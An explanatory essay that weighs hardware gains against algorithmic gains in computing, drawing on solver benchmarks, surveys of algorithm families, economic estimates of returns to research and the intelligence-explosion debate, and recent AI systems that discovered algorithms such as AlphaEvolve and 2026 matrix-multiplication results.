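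Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and algorithmic gains separately. To measure the hardware gain, they ran the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. According to their slides, the average time on 16 network problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56. A second test on 33 linear programs gave a similar factor. To measure the algorithmic gain, they ran commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the modern machine and used the fastest solver from each generation for each problem.

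| | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Hardware's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 43% |

The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. The extra cores, which are hardware, therefore account for part of the factors of 9 and 50. Companies had also tuned the newer solvers on the public test problems, so Koch and colleagues think their results may overstate progress.

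A larger omission has the opposite effect, because the factor of 50 covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems that the new ones solved, in 104 seconds on average. For these problems the compute-equivalent gain is unknown and may be very large. Koch and colleagues show that the measured speed-up depends heavily on how one counts the failures. If each failure counts as the full time limit, the speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Counting each failure as a hundred times the limit raises the 24-hour figure to 8,125.

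With faster computers, the old solvers would have solved few additional problems. Raising their time limit from two hours to a day, which allowed twelve times as much computing, added only 14 solved problems. The largest gains came from shrinking the search tree. On one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III took more than 32 hours and solved 28,354 linear programs, while a new solver on the new machine needed only one linear program and less than three seconds.

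This success has made extra processor cores less useful, though chips now improve mainly by adding them. Cores help most when a solver has many branches to explore at once, and better algorithms are designed to leave few. Koch and colleagues therefore judge that hardware and algorithms no longer reinforce each other as they used to. In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors, because these chips suit dense tables of numbers and the tables in planning problems are mostly zeros. Solvers have since begun to use them for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

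### The 43-million-fold speed-up

*Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by a council of scientists that advises the US president, contains one of the most quoted figures on software progress, from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

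The *New York Times* reported the claim. UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore’s Law* (2011), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes Ed Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report. He said algorithms had brought improvements that "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial". Measured in doublings, however, hardware contributed ten and algorithms a little over fifteen, so hardware accounts for about two fifths of the total even in this example.

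Bixby's slides contain a measurement that matches the claim, for a linear program with 1,584,000 variables and 401,640 constraints. On a single Pentium 4, the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the 82 years in the claim look calculated rather than measured on an old machine. A computer from 1988 could hardly have held the problem in memory. Even in 1999, according to Koch and colleagues, the largest linear program that fitted on a machine with 512 MB had about 1.7 million variables.

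The factor of 43,000 is real, but it comes from an unusually large problem. Koch and colleagues cite work by Bixby in which better algorithms and faster machines had each made linear programming about a thousand times faster by 2001. They also cite a test of 677 linear programs in which 2001 software was only 2.3 times as fast as 1997 software on average, but over 20 times as fast on problems with more than 500,000 constraints. The end date also makes algorithmic progress look faster, since Bixby sees little progress in linear programming after 2004. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought Grötschel had very likely picked the example because its speed-up was large.

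In mixed-integer programming, the measured speed-up depends heavily on the method of averaging, even with thousands of problems. Bixby multiplied the speed-ups between successive versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 and got a factor of 29,530. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the same first and last versions that gave a factor of 68. The time limit probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, so the direct comparison doesn't measure how much longer it would have taken on the rest. Comparing successive versions reduces this problem because their speeds are closer.

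The choice between these figures can reverse the result of a swap test. Bixby estimates that modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. He puts the total software gain at 1.3 million, so he must be assuming that hardware became about 4,300 times faster. If 68 replaces 29,530, the software gain falls to about 2,900, and the old software on the modern machine would be slightly faster. Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a solver, designed and analysed a 21-year benchmark of this kind.

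### Six domains

Grace looked for a broader pattern across SAT, board games, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, industrial planning and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. By that estimate, hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

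The individual domains differ more than Grace's range suggests. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, which ran all the solvers on fixed hardware, performance improved by 5–15% a year. Over twenty years, that would be a 3-fold to 16-fold gain, less than the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured. Some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year. For one kind of physics simulation, Grace quotes a thousandfold gain from hardware between 1970 and 1995 and a further ten-million-fold gain from theory and algorithms, but the figures come from a report that argued for funding such simulations.

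Factoring records don't show how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from more computing. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind each record also rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990.

### Why bigger problems gain more

Much of the variation comes from the size of the problems. Suppose a program has to sort n items. A simple method compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. A better method sorts small groups and repeatedly merges them, which takes about n log n steps. Here log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

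| Items | Steps with n² | Steps with n log n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million |

At a billion steps per second, sorting the longest list takes about 32 years with the simple method and 30 seconds with the better one.

Faster hardware makes the better method more valuable because it lets people sort longer lists. A machine that can run a trillion steps can sort a million items with the simple method, and the better method is 50,000 times as efficient at that length. A machine a thousand times faster can sort about 32 million items with the simple method, and the better method is then about 1.3 million times as efficient. The faster hardware alone has therefore raised the better method's compute-equivalent gain 25-fold.

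On a small machine the better method may not be worth using. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still be slower on small problems if it has a large overhead. If every step of the merging method took a hundred times as long, the two methods would take equally long to sort about 1,000 items, and someone who only sorted a few hundred would do better to keep the simple one.

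In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers covering a large part of computer science and found 113 algorithm families, each containing the known algorithms for one problem. For 110 families, they calculated how much less work the best algorithm does than the first and compared the yearly improvement with that of processors.

| Problem size | Yearly gain of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
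|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Most of those that did improve kept up with hardware on problems of a million items or more. 14% of the families gained more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. The median family improves faster than hardware only when problems reach about a trillion items.

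Progress within a family comes in jumps. One of the 113 problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had cut this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements cut the number of steps about a trillionfold in five years. No algorithm can grow more slowly than n, because it has to read the whole list.

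Sherry and Thompson compared the algorithms by how the number of steps grows with problem size, ignoring fixed overheads. Using the actual number of steps gave nearly the same results in the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct it. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because its theoretically fastest methods had such large overheads that, to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody had ever used them.

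Their rules also leave out much practical progress. They counted only exact algorithms, judged each by its worst case, and gave no credit for replacing one exponential-time algorithm with another. SAT and mixed-integer solvers can still take exponential time on the worst problems, so the advances that Fichte, Koch and their colleagues measured would not count under these rules.

### Why the two rates look similar

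In the figures Grace had collected, the rates at which algorithms and hardware improved seemed to be within a factor of two of each other. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why the rates should be so similar, since huge companies with large research departments make chips, while algorithms, in his description, come more from many small artisans who watch and copy one another.

Hanson considered several common causes, such as better programming tools, but favoured the explanation that better hardware leads to better algorithms. On this view, there may always be many decent ideas for better algorithms, but most take too much computing power to explore at the time. As computers improve, researchers can test more of these ideas and find some that work. He later added that people may already know better algorithms whose overhead is too high for small machines. If he is right, governments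 should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway. Software that tries to improve itself would also have less room to improve rapidly.

The sorting example and Knuth's solvers show that hardware can raise the value of a known algorithm. The evidence that hardware determines how fast new algorithms are invented is weaker. Hanson predicted that progress would slow for algorithms that carry out one step at a time, because hardware for such work was improving more slowly, but would not slow for parallel algorithms. Linear programming roughly fits this prediction, if Bixby is right that it has advanced little since 2004. Mixed-integer programming fits less well, since Bixby reports a 43-fold software gain between 2009 and 2017, or about 60% a year, and Koch and colleagues found that solvers were still improving with every release after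 the gains from hardware had "gone mostly stale".

The coincidence may also be smaller than it appears, because people tend to study and report on problems that have improved. Grace warned that this could bias her own survey. She trusted competitions planned in advance more than reviews written afterwards, and in SAT the reviews did show much faster progress. Sherry and Thompson chose problems because textbooks covered them, whether or not they had improved, and found no typical rate close to that of hardware. Half of their algorithm families barely improved, and a seventh improved far faster than hardware.

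The timing of discoveries is also a problem for Hanson's explanation. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time. That share fell in later decades, while computers kept getting faster. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit, that the easier discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods, which their survey does not count.

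## More computer scientists and what they produced

Cheap computing can also improve software indirectly by drawing more people into the field. *Why early singularities are softer* lists this among the benefits of better hardware, noting that more clever people took computer science degrees and invented things as information technology spread. But Sandberg saw little sign that the field's twentyfold growth since 1970 had a large effect.

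### A twentyfold larger field

Sandberg's post gives no source for the twentyfold figure, which amounts to growth of about 8% a year over forty years. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, counted authors publishing on several topics in OpenAlex, a database of research literature. Their results imply that over roughly the two decades to 2018, the number of authors grew by about 9% a year for SAT solvers and 7.5% for linear programming. Sandberg's figure is therefore plausible for the older parts of computer science.

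The field of AI has grown much faster. The same counts imply that the number of authors writing about deep learning for computer vision grew by almost 90% a year between 2012 and 2022, though from a tiny base. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but these totals include people who do no research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of research on AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems.

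The number of papers is a poor measure of what these computer scientists produced. A paper that saves no computing counts as much as the one that introduced the Transformer, and methods that companies keep secret aren't counted at all. Researchers who study innovation often use paper counts to measure the effort that went into a field rather than its output. If a field publishes twice as many papers, it may have made twice as much progress or hired twice as many people.

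### Ten thousand people for one year

Sandberg blamed serial bottlenecks for the disappointing result. A thousand researchers with ten years can run ten rounds of year-long experiments, using the results of each round to design the next. Ten thousand researchers with one year can run ten times as many experiments at once, but only in one round. Many of them will also have the same ideas and duplicate one another's work.

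A larger field may not have proportionally more of the people who make the rare inventions, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that simply add up researchers, because such models imply that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one.

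Economists put the effect of numbers into a formula, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. For software it is

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ / A^β,

where A is the efficiency of the software, I the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ a constant. The exponent λ describes how well people work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of their effort is wasted. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

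Under this formula, ten thousand people working for one year achieve as much as a thousand people working for 10^λ years. If λ is 1, that is ten years, and Sandberg was wrong. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39, which gives about two and a half years and supports him. Their median estimate for computer vision is 1.4, but the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 6, which is compatible with almost any view.

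The formula overstates how much very large teams can achieve. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, as Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In practice, the researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

### The return to research

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Doubling the input eventually quadruples efficiency if the return is 2, and raises it by about 41% if the return is one half. Progress continues even with a return below 1, as long as the field keeps growing. If the number of researchers stays the same and improvements keep getting harder to find, progress slows whatever the return is.

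With a return of 0.83, the estimate for chess, Sandberg's twentyfold increase in computer scientists would eventually raise software efficiency by a factor of 20^0.83, or 12. With a return of 1.44, the estimate for computer vision, the factor would be about 75. Even the larger gain is equivalent to only about six doublings of compute, whereas a billionfold improvement in hardware is thirty doublings. The extra people could have been well worth hiring and still have made little difference compared with the hardware. The modest gain in machine intelligence is therefore weak evidence for a serial bottleneck.

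Better hardware has needed more researchers too. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is the best-known evidence that research becomes less productive over time. But an 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with close to five doublings of chip density, a higher return than any of the estimates for software below.

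Bloom and colleagues found a return of only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of college-educated men. Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data with a different method and got 0.25, but they doubt that either figure means much. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The data are even consistent with the number of researchers having no effect.

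Bloom and colleagues knew that research input was hard to measure. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not count all the research that had contributed to it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who argue that the result for Moore's law is especially sensitive to which researchers are counted.

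### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research in five kinds of software:

| Software | Research input | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
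| SAT solvers | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The range is a 95% interval for chess and a 90% interval for the others. The figure for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, measures how much experience a program needs, not how much compute.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives most weight to chess, which has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests the project ran. They found statistically significant evidence that more tests led to faster progress. The link could partly reflect reverse causation, if people put more effort into the engine when it seemed promising. Volunteers' computers run the tests, so the count measures computing power at least as much as programmers' work.

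The chess estimate also depends on how many rating points a doubling in speed adds. Erdil and colleagues converted rating points into efficiency using about 99 points per doubling. The estimated return is inversely proportional to that number, so it would be above 1 if a doubling added less than about 82 points, a value well within the range that Hippke measured for Stockfish 8.

The choice of method affects the estimated return even more. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, but this calculation is reliable only when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time.

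For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. The SAT estimate is the only one whose range lies entirely above 1, but the evidence for it is weak. Fichte and colleagues had concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues took this to mean that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, as chips did. That rate gives a return of 4.2. Progress was slower in the SAT competitions Grace examined, at 5–15% a year, and dividing that by the 9% growth in authors gives a return between 0.6 and 1.7.

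For language models, the estimated return to research changes by a factor of two depending on the measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill first used the number of papers on deep learning for language and got a return of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. This count leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, Transformers use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that came largely from computer vision.

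They then measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Each year, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and language models became about three times as efficient. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input, the estimated return is about 0.96. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

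### People or experiments

OpenAI's research depends heavily on compute as well as people. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of its research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that only about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of released models. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a released model.

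If researchers can easily do without experiments, hiring more researchers will speed up progress even when the supply of chips is fixed. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will increase its compute per employee by σ%. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

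Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two models. A model that counts all research compute alike gives 2.58, which would make people and compute good substitutes. A model that counts the number of experiments as large as the biggest training runs gives −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

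The results conflict because the price of an operation fell relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose. Operations became so much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more compute, that compute's share of their spending rose, which suggests that they were replacing people with compute. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive. The companies still spent a larger share on such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

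Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers could reliably predict a full-sized model's performance from models a thousandth of the size, they would rarely need to run the expensive experiments. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

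The data are too poor to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, estimated many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements, and could not separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

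Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much depends on σ when it is below 1. If people and compute have equal weight in the standard formula and the amount of compute is fixed, an unlimited number of researchers can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
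| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible for AI research, because many excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. Economists have also usually measured σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying their estimates to a millionfold increase in researchers is a very long extrapolation.

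Forethought also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so fewer full-sized experiments are possible, yet software progress has not slowed. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, progress should have slowed. But some of the gains in language models came from using older ideas at a larger scale, which could also explain why measured progress stayed fast.

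An experiment could settle more than further analysis of these records. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Software that improves itself

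These estimates have attracted attention mainly because of a debate about what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software. In a software intelligence explosion, better software would keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. A return of 1 becomes a threshold in this scenario because the size of the research workforce would depend on the software's efficiency.

Forethought illustrates this with a program that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the program is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two copies need 3 months to write the next six papers, and four copies need 4.5 months to write the eighteen after that, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the successive doublings take 2 months,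 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. The return to research is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Most central estimates of the return for software are above 1, which is the main empirical argument that an explosion is possible. Ho thinks software has improved faster than many of these estimates assume, which would raise the return further. Tadepalli separates the number of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and finds that both must improve quickly enough for an explosion. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion.

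The strongest reason for doubt is again compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if σ is 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research, fixing the amount of compute cuts the estimated return to a third. That lowers their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, a sustained explosion is even less likely.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that, as of September 2026, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. It estimates that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been about 9% per point, though this seems to be rising.

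People on different sides of this debate give fairly similar odds. Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Ho, who expects compute to be a serious constraint, gives software progress on that scale about a 15% chance.

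## AI systems that produce computer science

Computing power can also contribute directly to computer science when it is used to search for new algorithms. Sandberg's account of the 2010 talk listed the automatic evolution of algorithms among the things that better hardware had helped. At the time, this mainly meant genetic programming, which found only small programs. In 2026, AI models answered decades-old open questions about the speed of algorithms, but they still did poorly on whole research projects.

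### Breeding small programs

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, each a short formula or a few instructions. The computer runs every program on test cases and scores it. It then makes a new population by copying the better programs, swapping parts between them and changing a few parts at random. After many rounds, the best program may solve the problem.

John Koza, the computer scientist who did most to develop genetic programming, argued that its results improved with the available compute. Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, the compute his group used grew about a hundred-thousandfold, partly because its runs were longer. The group's results progressed from textbook exercises to circuits that matched patented designs, and then to new designs that the group thought worth patenting.

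Koza's group also improved its methods and took on harder problems over those years, so this historical record, unlike a swap test, doesn't show what the old methods would have achieved on the new machines. Many of the best results were in fields such as circuit design, where a simulator can score each candidate automatically.

Blind search for programs gains little from faster machines. If each symbol in a program has 20 possible values, there are 20^d programs of length d, so a computer that can test 100,000 times as many programs can search only those about four symbols longer. A search that keeps the best-scoring programs does much better when partly correct programs score higher than wrong ones, because it can build on them. But most random changes to a long program break it, and genetic programming did not become a practical way to write large software.

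### Matrix multiplication as a game

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, as Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, sets out. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The bottom-left entry of the answer, for example, is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, and Strassen calculated it as

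(a₂₁ + a₂₂)·b₁₁ + a₂₂·(b₂₁ − b₁₁).

This still takes two multiplications, but both products are useful again for other entries, which is how the method saves one overall.

A fast method for multiplying small matrices also gives a fast method for large ones, as Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024). A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method can multiply two of them with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling in size multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so the total for n×n matrices grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

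AlphaTensor, a 2022 system from DeepMind based on AlphaZero, searched for such methods by playing a game for one player:

1. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of entries belong in each entry of the answer.
2. For each move, the program designs one multiplication. It chooses which entries to add together on each side and where to use the product, then subtracts the result from the board.
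3. The game ends when every number on the board is zero. Each move costs a point, so the best game uses the fewest multiplications.

AlphaTensor chooses its moves and learns from its games the same way AlphaZero does. The board reaches zero only if the multiplications add up to exactly the right answer, so every game that reaches zero produces a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor could therefore play millions of games without anyone checking them.

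AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The forum post *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022) describes a quick reply by Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, who used a computer search without a neural network to reduce AlphaTensor's new record for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95.

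DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for methods that ran fast when timed on particular chips. DeepMind reported that these methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual methods on those chips. They may lose their advantage on a different chip, so part of this gain comes from matching the method to the chip.

### Language models that edit programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, returns to the idea of breeding programs but lets a language model make the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts as a generator, which proposes variations on the better programs, and an evaluator, which scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives the steps:

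1. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and the evaluator.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models suggest changes to the code.
4. The system compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs go back into the database. The system also keeps some variety, for example by letting separate groups of programs develop side by side.

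Language models have learned what working code looks like, so they make far fewer useless attempts than random mutation does. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions, while FunSearch, its earlier system of the same kind, had used millions. Better models thus replaced much of the trial and error, but training them took much more compute than Koza ever had.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its more practical applications as data centre scheduling, chip design and faster code for multiplying matrices. DeepMind said that the new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and that faster code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These savings are worth a lot of money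 at Google's size, but as compute-equivalent gains they are only about 1.01-fold, compared with estimates of threefold or more a year for all software progress in language models.

The largest models may not be essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that used freely available models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. People still contributed a great deal, since an evaluator that takes little computing to run can take a lot of work to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

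### An exponent of exactly 9/4

The number of operations needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. The product has n² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be 2. By 2024, researchers had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it proved that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which assumes that a faster method exists and reaches a contradiction. Such a method could be used repeatedly to shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough shrinking would make the networks smaller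 than a separate proof allows, so a faster method cannot exist.

The table shows how many steps each exponent implies for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring overhead:

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.792 | 150 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

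AlphaEvolve's method improves on the previous best way to multiply 4×4 matrices, but when it is applied recursively to larger matrices, its exponent is much worse than that of methods people had already found.

As in the sorting example, a large overhead can make the method with the better exponent slower in practice. If each step of a method with exponent 9/4 took a thousand times as long as a step of the ordinary method, the two would be equally fast at 10,000 rows. If each step took a million times as long, they would be equally fast only at 100 million rows. Real programs must also move data in and out of memory and limit rounding errors. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing.

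The lower bound does, however, limit future software progress. Doubling the size of very large matrices will multiply the work by at least about 4.8, no matter what algorithm is used. Once algorithms reach that bound, only lower overhead or faster hardware can speed up the multiplication further.

Several mathematicians quickly re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete version of the method. The exponent itself is formalized in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such checking is valuable because OpenAI's results can contain errors. In October the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formalized, after a sign error came to light.

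Checking a proof is easier than recognising what is important in it. In *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, Faisal (2026) reports that the November paper also answered a second old question, about how large a circuit must be to test whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication. The model is internal and unnamed, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how much compute it used.

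### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The simplest fast approach looks up, for each pair of numbers, whether the third number needed is in the list, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The classical method checks, for each pair of points, whether going through each of the other points gives a shorter route, which takes about n³ steps for n points.

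For decades, researchers could reduce these running times only slightly, and many came to assume that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by achieving exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 for whole numbers of moderate size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm.

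The algorithm multiplies a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer are needed. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method computes the whole answer by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller parts. The new algorithm skips any part that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different formulas, without success. The formula that worked has many zeros, and different entries of the answer share much of the remaining work.

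The next step uses reductions, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. Researchers had built a large network of them to show that many problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths. Reductions also turn a fast algorithm for one problem into fast algorithms for problems that can be turned into it, so this discovery also improved the exponents for comparing tree structures, packing a knapsack and many other tasks. It does not help with problems that have reductions only in the other direction. For example, nobody has yet found a comparably faster way to tell whether three of n points in a plane lie on a line.

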